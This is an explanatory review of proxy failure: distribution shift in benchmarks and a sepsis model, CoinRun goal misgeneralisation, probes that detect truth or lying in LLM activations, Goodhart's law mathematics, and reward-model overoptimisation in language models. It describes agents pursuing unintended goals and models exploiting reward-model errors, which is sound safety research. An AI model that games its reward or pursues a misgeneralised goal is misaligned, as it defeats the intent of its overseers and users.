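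*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) got similar results for two mathematics benchmarks without using training data for them. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from how familiar each model already is with the type of task. This could explain why the ImageNet ranking held up so well, since those classifiers had mostly learned from the same training images. But the disagreement still matters to anyone who plans to use a language model without fine-tuning.

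Larger models seem to depend less on exact wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on the same questions in different words. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also answered more consistently, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, which may be partly because a model can be consistently wrong.

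### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Epic, a medical-records software company, supplies many US hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients are more likely to survive sepsis if doctors treat it early. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, outside the data Epic had used to develop it. The model gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time (an AUC of 0.63), compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. It would have raised an alert for 18% of the stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the alerts would have been correct.

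*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of Epic's sepsis model outside Epic's data, with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. A hospital that relied on another hospital's good result could therefore have adopted a model that predicted sepsis no better than chance among its own patients.

That model used the same risk-factor weights in every hospital. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were probably false,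 because the positive predictive value was low. The improvement isn't evidence that a sepsis model trained in one hospital can work in another, because the new version is retrained in each one.

Even a high AUC may overstate how useful the alarm is. The second version's inputs include the medicines a patient has received, so its score might rise because a doctor already suspects an infection. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that similarly relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Some sepsis studies also judge the model by each patient's highest score during the stay, which could come too late to help. The two versions are hard to compare directly because studies define sepsis and count predictions differently.

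### The coin at the end of the level

Agents can take shortcuts too. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned the game by trial and error, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated this training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

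When researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but doesn't pursue the intended goal. The agent couldn't have learned the difference from the reward, since reaching the coin and reaching the end had always happened together in training. Unlike a classifier that gives wrong answers in a new domain, an agent that fails this way may pursue the wrong outcome very competently.

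The agents missed the coin less often when some training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find it anywhere, including places where the coin had never been during training. Heading for the wall no longer worked every time once the coin and the wall were even slightly apart.

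*CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had moved, and correctly pursued the coin. Its method is a version of the concept extrapolation that Armstrong and Gorman proposed.

These agents learned a single game from scratch, so we can't infer how often a large language model would pursue the wrong goal. But varied training has a similar benefit for larger models that answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 and 11 billion parameters on images that contained misleading cues. The more kinds of cue the training included, the better the models did on kinds they hadn't seen. But they did worse on ordinary images, presumably because the cues are often helpful there. *MVI-Bench* (2025) adds that shortcuts remain hard to remove when the training data gives the right answers without reasons.

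### Reading truth from a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true. To train one, researchers give the model many statements that they have labelled true or false, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They then choose a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

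$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. We can think of $w$ as a direction, and of the probe as measuring how far the activations lie along it.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to detect whether statements are true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed these probes could fail on sentences containing "not". A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" might detect only whether the two places belong together. It would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false.

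*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained to tell true from false on simple statements can fail on negated ones, depending on which layer of the language model they use. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on simple statements. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds. Someone choosing a layer by its accuracy on simple statements would therefore have had no reason to avoid the early layers.

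Some geometry helps explain why a probe can work, fail or reverse. Let $\delta$ be the average difference between the activations of true and false statements in a new domain. The average difference in the probe's score is then

$$w \cdot \delta = \|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the probe's direction and the direction of truth in the new domain. Suppose that true and false statements are three standard deviations apart, and that activations vary equally in every direction. If the two directions are the same, the AUC is 0.98. At 60 degrees it is 0.86, and at 90 degrees it is 0.5. Beyond 90 degrees, the probe tends to rate false statements above true ones.

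*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports angles near the bad end of this range. Its probes generally failed when moved between tasks such as trivia and reading comprehension, because the direction for truth differed between tasks. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did well on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, when tested with Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models. They generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. So training a probe on examples that resemble the test isn't always best, perhaps because simple facts contain fewer other features that happen to go with truth.

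*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, suggests that both results are plausible. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of honesty. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model says what the user wants to hear, didn't work on the five types. Probes trained on a form of lying the paper calls "expectation-inverted" also failed on them, with an AUC of about 0.28, well below chance. All of these probes were nearly perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on.

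Further training of the language model can also change how well a probe transfers. In the same study, probes transferred better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models than in the chat models trained from them. A probe validated on a base model might therefore need retesting after the model is trained as a chat assistant.

Harmfulness may be no easier to detect in new settings than truth. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for different kinds of harm, combined them, and tested the result on 100 harmful requests and 100 school mathematics problems from other datasets. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probe caught most of the harmful requests. In Qwen2-7B, a model of similar size, it wrongly classified many more of them as safe. Mathematics is also an easy contrast, because a probe could tell the two sets apart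 by topic. A harmless question on a harmful topic, such as the history of poisoning, would be a harder test.

Broader training helps here as well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a single probe trained on all the kinds of statement did well on every one of them, including sycophancy. So Llama-3.3-70B has at least one direction that separates true from false across all these domains, even though probes trained on a single domain often missed it. But the combined probe's training included every kind of lie in the test, so we can't tell from its high scores how well it would do on a new kind.

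## Why does selecting or optimising on a proxy weaken it?

Classifiers and probes often fail because the cases they meet have changed. A proxy can also fail because people have started to rely on it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People usually credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 article on audits of British universities, but Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the rewording to Keith Hoskin a year earlier. (The "target" in that sentence is the number people aim at, so it is the proxy and not the thing they care about.)

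The American economist Robert Lucas published a closely related argument in 1976. Economists were forecasting the effects of new policies from relations they had found in past data. Lucas objected that these relations depend on what people expect, and that people change their expectations when the policy changes. Suppose that unemployment $u$ depends on inflation $\pi$ and on the inflation $\pi^e$ that people expected when they agreed their wages, all in per cent:

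$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

As long as people expect 2% inflation, a year with 4% inflation has 4% unemployment, because prices have risen faster than wages and hiring has become cheaper. A government that knew only this pattern might hold inflation at 6%, hoping to get 3% unemployment. This would work at first, but once people expected 6% inflation, they would ask for higher wages, and unemployment would return to 5%. The equation relating unemployment to actual and expected inflation would still hold, but the government had treated expected inflation as a constant.

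### Four mechanisms

Lucas described one way that using a relation can spoil it. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional mechanism comes from noise. Any imperfect proxy equals the target plus some error, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for large errors. This is part of why the boy with the longest feet in his class is unlikely to be its best reader.

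In the extremal mechanism, very high proxy values may lie in a range where the usual relation between proxy and target doesn't hold. Sometimes the relation was always more complicated than people thought, as when a straight-line forecast from foot length overestimated the reading ability of the child with the longest feet in the school. In other cases, a different process produces the extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than their makers designed them for. An engineer who selected the highest readings would find more storm damage than the readings implied.

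In the causal mechanism, someone acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between the proxy and its target. For example, giving children larger shoes changes their shoe size but not their age. Similarly, scores on two school tests might correlate partly because some pupils are better than others at taking tests. If a teacher trains all the pupils until they are equally good at test technique, scores on both tests may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall, making each test a poorer guide to the other.

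The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill them. Lucas's workers are a milder case, because they only wanted to protect their wages, not to mislead the government.

Noise and unusual cases can weaken a proxy even when people only use it to select. A researcher who selected pupils by the shoe sizes in old school records would face both problems, but the pupils couldn't have changed their shoes to influence her selection.

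### Choosing the best of a hundred

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a university admits students by an exam, and a student's exam score $P$ is ability $T$ plus luck $N$:

$$P = T + N$$

If a student's score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent and each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and ability is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Since ability and luck vary equally, a student's expected ability is half the score.

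The table shows what happens as the university becomes more selective.

| Students admitted | Correlation of score and ability among them | Average score | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 4.76 | 2.38 |
| Top one in a million | 0.19 | 7.00 | 3.50 |

The correlation falls because the admitted students have similar scores. If $v$ is the variance of scores among them, as a share of the variance among all applicants, then their correlation is

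$$r = \sqrt{\frac{v}{1 + v}}$$

For the top 1%, $v$ is a little under 0.10. Students with the same score still differ in ability as much as they did before selection, so most of the variation in ability among admitted students is unrelated to their scores.

If the university has 100 applicants and one place, the student with the highest score will have an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected ability of about 1.8. The rest of the score is luck. If the university could measure ability directly, it could choose the most able applicant, whose expected ability is 2.5. Choosing by exam score still gives 71% of the improvement over random choice that choosing by ability would give.

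*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of the four mechanisms, objects that this isn't Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone used it and is no worse at the top end. The calculation shows ordinary regression to the mean, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another. If this counted as Goodhart's law, the law would mean little more than that imperfect measures give imperfect results.

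The objection is right about admissions. An extra point on the exam predicts half a point more expected ability among the best applicants, just as it does among average ones, so the university should still take the highest scorer. The objection is less convincing if the score is used again after admission, for instance to award a prize. The higher scorer of two random applicants is the abler one 75% of the time, but this falls to a little under 60% for two students from the top 1%. Selection has therefore weakened the score as a guide for awarding the prize, though only by narrowing the range of scores.

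### Why rare errors can spoil a good proxy

More selection always helped in the exam example, but this depends on the tail of the noise, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Normal noise has a light tail, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Other kinds of error have heavy tails. For example, a clerk who misplaces a decimal point can make a score ten or a hundred times too high.

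Suppose a charity scores projects whose true values lie evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The errors in the scores are independent of the true values and follow a power law, with a minimum of 0.1. The chance that an error exceeds $x$ is

$$P(N > x) = \left(\frac{0.1}{x}\right)^3$$

Most errors are small, and across all projects the scores correlate with true value at 0.96. If the charity funds the top 10% of projects by score, their average true value is 0.92, close to the 0.95 it could achieve with perfect information. If it funds only the top 1%, the average falls to 0.85. For the top 0.1% it is 0.72, and for the top one in a million it is 0.52, hardly better than choosing at random.

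The expected true value of projects that score above a threshold $m$, for any threshold of at least 1.1, is

$$E[T \mid P > m] = \frac{m}{2m - 1}$$

which approaches 0.5 as $m$ grows. To score above 10, a perfect project needs an error above 9 and a worthless one needs an error above 10. With this power law, the smaller error is only 1.4 times as likely as the larger one, so the score reveals very little about which kind of project it is. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the smaller error would be almost 15,000 times as likely.

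El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the correlation can even become negative among the selected cases. This can happen with power-law errors, because errors above a given level exceed it by an average amount proportional to that level. In the charity's case, a worthless project needs an error above 2 to pass the threshold score of 2. Errors above 2 average 3, so worthless projects that pass have an average score of 3. A perfect project needs an error above only 1, and perfect projects that pass have an average score of 2.5. Among the projects that pass, a higher score therefore suggests a less valuable project.

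They suggest that with heavy-tailed errors of this kind, selecting a fraction of cases smaller than about $\sqrt{1/r^2 - 1}$, where $r$ is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the smallest fraction this rule allows is 14%. The rule is cautious. Under it, the charity would fund no fewer than the top 30% of projects, whose average true value is 0.84, although funding only the top 8% would raise the average to its peak of 0.92.

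Selection can make a proxy more informative if the target has a heavier tail than the noise. An investor might face this situation if a few start-ups are worth thousands of times more than the rest. An enormous score is then much more likely to reflect an enormous value than an enormous error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when the correlation among the selected cases falls to about zero, and strong when it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi later added a benign case and redefined the weak and strong cases mainly by what happens to the target. The table uses the later definitions.

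| Regime | Expected target as selection gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises towards its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | The target has a heavy tail and the noise a light one |
| Benign | Rises towards its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero | The university's exam |
| Weak | Stays below a level short of its maximum | The charity's scores |
| Strong | Falls towards its minimum | The largest errors occur where the target is lowest |

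The charity's scores are a strong case by the older definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but a weak case by the newer one, because the projects it funds never become worse than average. The newer definitions seem more useful to someone making a choice, because they describe what that person will get. The university can keep selecting under these definitions, even though the correlation among its students is disappearing.

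### Errors that depend on the target

The charity's errors were independent of true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with independent errors, the effect of selecting on a proxy depends largely on the tails of the error and target distributions. If the error's tail is heavy and the target's is sufficiently lighter, the expected target falls back to its ordinary average as selection gets stronger. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected target grows without limit.

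In practice, a proxy's errors often depend on the target. For example, people running a bad project have more reason to invent data than people running a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting on the proxy can do unlimited harm when the errors have a heavier tail where the target is worse, even if they average zero at every level of the target.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either if they depend on the target. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for cases within one standard deviation of the average, and measures all other cases exactly. An extremely high proxy value is then much more likely to come from a mediocre case with a large error than from an excellent one. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected target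 goes to 0 as selection gets stricter. The limit is 1, because the best of the mediocre cases need the smallest errors to reach a high proxy value, but their broader point holds, since even very strict selection brings only a modest gain.

They were mainly interested in language models. Developers often train these to do well on a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Since the reward model makes mistakes, developers also penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour. They usually measure the departure by the KL divergence,

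$$D = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ and $p(x)$ is the probability that the new one does.

This penalty fails if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gives an answer whose reward is too high by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Its reward would be too high by more than a million only once in $10^{18}$ answers. A new model that gave such an answer once in 100,000 times would raise the average reward by at least 10. The other 99,999 answers would be the same as before, so the divergence would be only about 0.0003 and users would notice hardly any improvement. If rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

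Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were broadly consistent with light tails. But other researchers have seen a language model's answers get worse as it is optimised harder against a reward model. This wouldn't happen if the errors in the reward were light-tailed and independent of the answers' quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, and that the answers with the most inflated rewards tend to be bad.

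### What happens to things the proxy leaves out

Many proxies measure only part of what matters, unlike those discussed so far, which measure the right thing with some error. If a school rewards teachers for their pupils' reading speed, for example, its measure leaves out comprehension.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models optimising on a proxy as a problem of limited resources. In the model, the world has several features, such as speed and comprehension, and more of each is better. Raising any feature uses resources, so nobody can raise all of them indefinitely. A person gives a machine a proxy that depends on some of the features, and the machine keeps improving the proxy. The paper proves that if this process settles down, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one of those features were still above its minimum, the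 machine could reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designers tell it to maximise revenue plus engagement. If it gives up diversity and well-being equally, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1 by the time revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

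The proof assumes that reducing one feature always frees resources for the others, which isn't true of every pair of features. Children who understand a text can probably read it aloud faster, so a school that stopped teaching comprehension might also lower its pupils' reading speeds. A school that cared only about speed would then still teach some comprehension, though perhaps less than parents would want.

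If the features a proxy leaves out matter little, gains elsewhere may make up for losing all of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or pushes overall value below any given level. They prove that, under this condition, optimising any proxy that leaves out features eventually pushes overall value below any given level, provided that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

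### Neth's two conditions

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Their overall value is $x + y$, neither can be negative, and resources are limited:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best affordable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. But suppose beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise happiness alone. They end up with no beauty, and happiness reaches

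$$x = \log_2 19 \approx 4.25$$

Overall value has fallen from 6 to 4.25 if they started from $(3, 3)$, but risen from 4 to 4.25 if they started from $(2, 2)$.

Compactness holds from both starting points, so it can't explain why one group loses and the other gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a loss only if beauty could fall far enough. If it could fall to −10, the final value would be about −5.7, and both groups would lose badly. With a floor at zero, the group that started from $(2, 2)$ doesn't lose.

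Neth also objects that requiring compactness excludes too many cases, because compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. We could rescale value in the example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. Compactness would then fail, although maximising happiness would still lead people from $(3, 3)$ to a worse state. Both of Neth's objections are sound, and they show that the theorem is mainly about cases where an omitted feature can become extremely bad.

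He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has more than the minimum of at least one feature that the proxy leaves out. Maximising the proxy then never leads to a best state. The example meets this condition, since its best state includes a good deal of beauty. But maximising the proxy can still improve on the present state, as it did for the people who started from $(2, 2)$.

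Actual Balance requires that the proxy omits a feature that is above its minimum now, and whose loss would leave us worse off than we are now, however much we gained elsewhere. The condition holds at $(3, 3)$, because no attainable state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at $(2, 2)$. Whenever the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

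Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that optimising the proxy will drive the omitted features to their minimum, the condition adds only that this would be worse than what we have. It is still useful because people may be able to tell whether it holds without measuring anything precisely. In Neth's example, a university department counts publications. Its members can ask whether any number of papers would make up for all of them being insignificant. If not, they know that maximising the count would eventually leave them worse off than they are now, even if they can't say how significant a typical paper is.

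### How soon does it go wrong?

These results describe where optimisation ends, but not how it gets there or how long it takes. Starting from $(2, 2)$, people have unused resources and can raise happiness to 4 without giving up any beauty, which raises overall value from 4 to 6. After that, they have to give up beauty for more happiness. Each small gain in happiness at first reduces beauty by four times as much, and by the end value has fallen to 4.25. Stopping at $(4, 2)$ would have raised value eight times as much as going on to the end. The theorems also allow a route in which someone who cares only about happiness gets rid of the beauty immediately, moving from $(2, 2)$ to $(2.1, 0)$, so that value falls from 4 to 2.1 before it begins to recover.

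Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation helps at first under two further conditions. The proxy must cover the features where extra resources currently add the most value, and the optimiser must use any resources it frees by sacrificing other features. Starting from $(2, 4)$, where all the resources are in use, increasing happiness takes far fewer resources than increasing beauty. Trading beauty for happiness raises overall value from 6 to a peak of 6.64, reached when the two are equal, and further trading lowers it. A proxy can therefore be a good guide at first because people have neglected what it measures, and stop being one once that neglect has been corrected.

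Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for an AI system that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They measure how much information the goal contains about what its designer wants. For example, a designer who answers 10,000 either-or questions supplies at most 10,000 bits. They give conditions under which a safe goal would need an impractically large amount of information, so a sufficiently capable system would do worse than one that acted with no knowledge. Under the same conditions, a system with the right limits on its abilities would be useful. Their model assumes that the capable system always finds the best way to achieve its goal, an extreme that real systems may only approach.

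It is hard to know when to stop optimising because the proxy keeps rising as the target starts to fall. In Neth's example, happiness rises from 2 to 4.25, and nothing in its value shows that 4 is the point to stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI systems, because that would require a precise statement of the goal that the proxy replaced. They also regard the strong regime, in which further optimisation does harm, as a plausible default for such systems. That is harder to establish, since not knowing how a proxy's errors are distributed doesn't show that they have a heavy tail. Someone who can measure the target during optimisation could still see when it begins to fall.

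## How far do proxies drift in practice once people or machines aim at them?

In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague and began paying for dead rats. Rat catchers brought in more and more corpses, but there seemed to be as many rats in the sewers as before. The corpses became a nuisance, so the city offered the public one cent per tail instead, and residents delivered thousands. Then people noticed live rats without tails, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents began farming rats for the reward. When the officials ended the programme, people released their worthless rats and the rat population surged.

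John and colleagues use this case to explain what they call proxy failure. A regulator has a goal, and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the agents were the people bringing in tails, and the proxy was the number of tails. The officials could hardly have managed without a proxy, because nobody could count the rats in the sewers, and even with a perfect count they wouldn't have known whom to pay.

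They argue that pressure pushes the proxy away from the goal when two conditions are met. Agents must gain or lose something depending on the proxy, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that do less for the goal, or nothing at all, as there were several in Hanoi.

| Action | Tails delivered | Rats in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a wild rat | More | Fewer |
| Cutting off a rat's tail and letting it go | More | No change |
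| Breeding rats for their tails | More | More |
| Blocking a way into the sewers | No change | Fewer |

The city paid the same for a tail however someone had obtained it, and paid nothing for blocking the sewers. John and colleagues think complex systems tend to offer more of these easy ways to score well on a proxy without serving its purpose, so proxies should fail more often in such systems. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

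### What holds the pressure back

The people of Hanoi gamed the reward deliberately, but agents can also exploit a proxy without intending to. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and one biologist watched eighteen newborn opossums race for thirteen teats. John and colleagues suggest that the race selects healthy offspring, using speed as a proxy for health. But a weak newborn that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly, so natural selection favours strong forearms, and marsupials are born with unusually strong ones.

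A proxy drifts less when whoever sets it suffers for choosing a bad one. A company that pays its staff for the wrong things loses money, and may go bankrupt if it doesn't stop. In one well-known story, the manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid typists by the keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. A manager can notice this and change the pay. Economists have also found that companies do better to reward a proxy less strongly when employees can distort it, which may be why so many pay fixed wages. A government department or a school system doesn't face bankruptcy in the same way, so a poor proxy may last longer there.

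Some proxies remain useful even when widespread cheating makes them very inaccurate. In a commentary on the article, the biologist Peter Nonacs points to the bright colours of poisonous animals, which harmless species often copy. Suppose a predator gains 1 from eating harmless prey and loses 10 from eating poisonous prey. It should then avoid brightly coloured prey unless more than 10 in 11 of them are harmless.

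A proxy can also inflate without getting worse at ranking individuals. If every newborn opossum's forearms became stronger by the same amount, they would all reach the teats sooner but in the same order, so the mother would still end up with the same offspring. But an observer who compared their speeds with those of earlier generations would wrongly conclude that newborns had become healthier.

### Is the proxy to blame?

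Another commentator, Tuomas Pernu, objected that the account lacks a fully general theory. He thought John and colleagues should drop words like "goal" and "agent" and use control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how one system keeps another in a desired state. An adaptive controller adjusts its behaviour to a target about which it has imperfect information. In Pernu's view, proxy failure occurs when the target is also an adaptive controller, so that each adjusts to the other. Whether the result is a failure then depends on which controller we judge it by. Drug addiction is a failure for the person, but the brain's dopamine system, which the drug stimulates, is working as it should. Pernu thought we could settle such questions only by looking at a larger system that contains both controllers.

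John and colleagues welcomed control theory as a research programme and agreed that a proxy fails only relative to a chosen regulator and goal. But they didn't accept that we should always judge a proxy from the standpoint of the larger system. An economy may grow by selling people addictive products, and we might reasonably care more about what those people want for themselves. They also pointed out that the state a controller aims for is itself a goal. Their reply is convincing, but neither their vocabulary nor Pernu's lets us predict how far or how soon a proxy will drift.

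Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals’ perverse effects on proxies*, argues that the goal is often to blame when a proxy fails. No single measure captures an abstract goal such as justice or safety, as checkmate does for winning at chess, so any proxy for it will be partly arbitrary. He thinks institutions can nevertheless last for centuries if their proxies give people the illusion of success. In Hanoi's case, he blames the officials' attempt to build a French city in the tropics, which was an impossible task because the French sewers were an ideal home for rats.

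John and colleagues agreed that proxies often make power look legitimate, and that some goals, such as recreating France in Vietnam, should be abandoned. But they thought Fernández-Dols went too far, because an imperfect proxy can bring people closer to an ideal they will never fully reach. His account of Hanoi is also incomplete. The sewers may explain why killing rats didn't reduce their number, but people farmed rats because the city paid for tails.

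In response to the commentaries, John and colleagues distinguished two ways a proxy can fail. In closed failure, pursuing the proxy makes it a worse measure, as in Hanoi. In open failure, the proxy is poor for other reasons, such as measurement error. Relying more heavily on the proxy tends to worsen a closed failure but may help with an open one.

### High-stakes and low-stakes tests

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort whatever it is meant to monitor. This became known as Campbell's law. He thought school tests, for example, could be good indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but not once teachers aimed at the scores.

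Researchers can check this by looking at how the same children, or similar ones, do on a second test of the same subject that has no consequences. If children have learned more mathematics, their scores should rise on both tests, so a gain that appears only on the test with consequences is probably inflated.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz et al., 1991) examined a large US school district that had replaced its standardised test with a new one. The average third-grade mathematics score immediately fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to roughly its old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and the children scored about half a school year lower on it than on the new test, which their teachers had been preparing them for. The recovery therefore seems to have come mostly from growing familiarity with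 the new test.

Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) found a similar pattern in Kentucky, which gave cash rewards to schools whose results improved on the state test. They compared these results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples children across the country and has no consequences for them or their schools. In fourth-grade reading, scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP scores didn't rise at all. In mathematics, gains on NAEP between 1992 and 1996 were only about a quarter as large as gains on the state test. Fourth-graders gained 0.61 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on NAEP, and eighth-graders gained 0.52 and 0.13.

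Part of the gap could reflect real learning that NAEP didn't test, since the two tests didn't cover exactly the same material. This would be a strange explanation for reading, though, where the whole gain disappeared. Children may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but they would have done so in both the first year and the last, which would lower both NAEP scores without necessarily shrinking the gain between them.

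From the mid-1990s, Chicago pupils in certain grades had to reach a minimum test score to move up, and schools with very low scores went on probation. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that scores then rose sharply compared with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils, however, did no better on the state's low-stakes exam. Jacob looked at individual questions and concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from greater effort. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made some repeat a year before the rules required it, and spent less time on science and social studies, which didn't count.

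Some teachers cheated. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's test records for classes with suspicious strings of identical answers and large gains that vanished the following year. They estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. But even if cheating raised scores in 5% of classrooms by one standard deviation, the city's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Gains as large as Kentucky's would need a more ordinary explanation, such as teachers dropping topics that never come up on the test. Those teachers may sincerely believe they are helping their pupils.

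Testing with consequences can also make children learn more. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every US state to test its pupils and act on the results. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared states that had already been doing this with states that had not. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations, but they found no improvement in reading. States didn't judge their schools by NAEP, so the children had probably learned more mathematics. Rising state mathematics scores may have overstated the improvement, but they probably reflected a real one.

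### When the target is a machine too

Researchers who train language models can measure both the proxy and a stand-in for the target throughout training, whereas schools can rarely compare a high-stakes test with an independent one every few weeks. The proxy is usually a reward model, and the target is what people prefer. Asking people at every stage would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with another reward model.

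This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, stayed fixed throughout and stood in for the target. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family, introduced in 2020.

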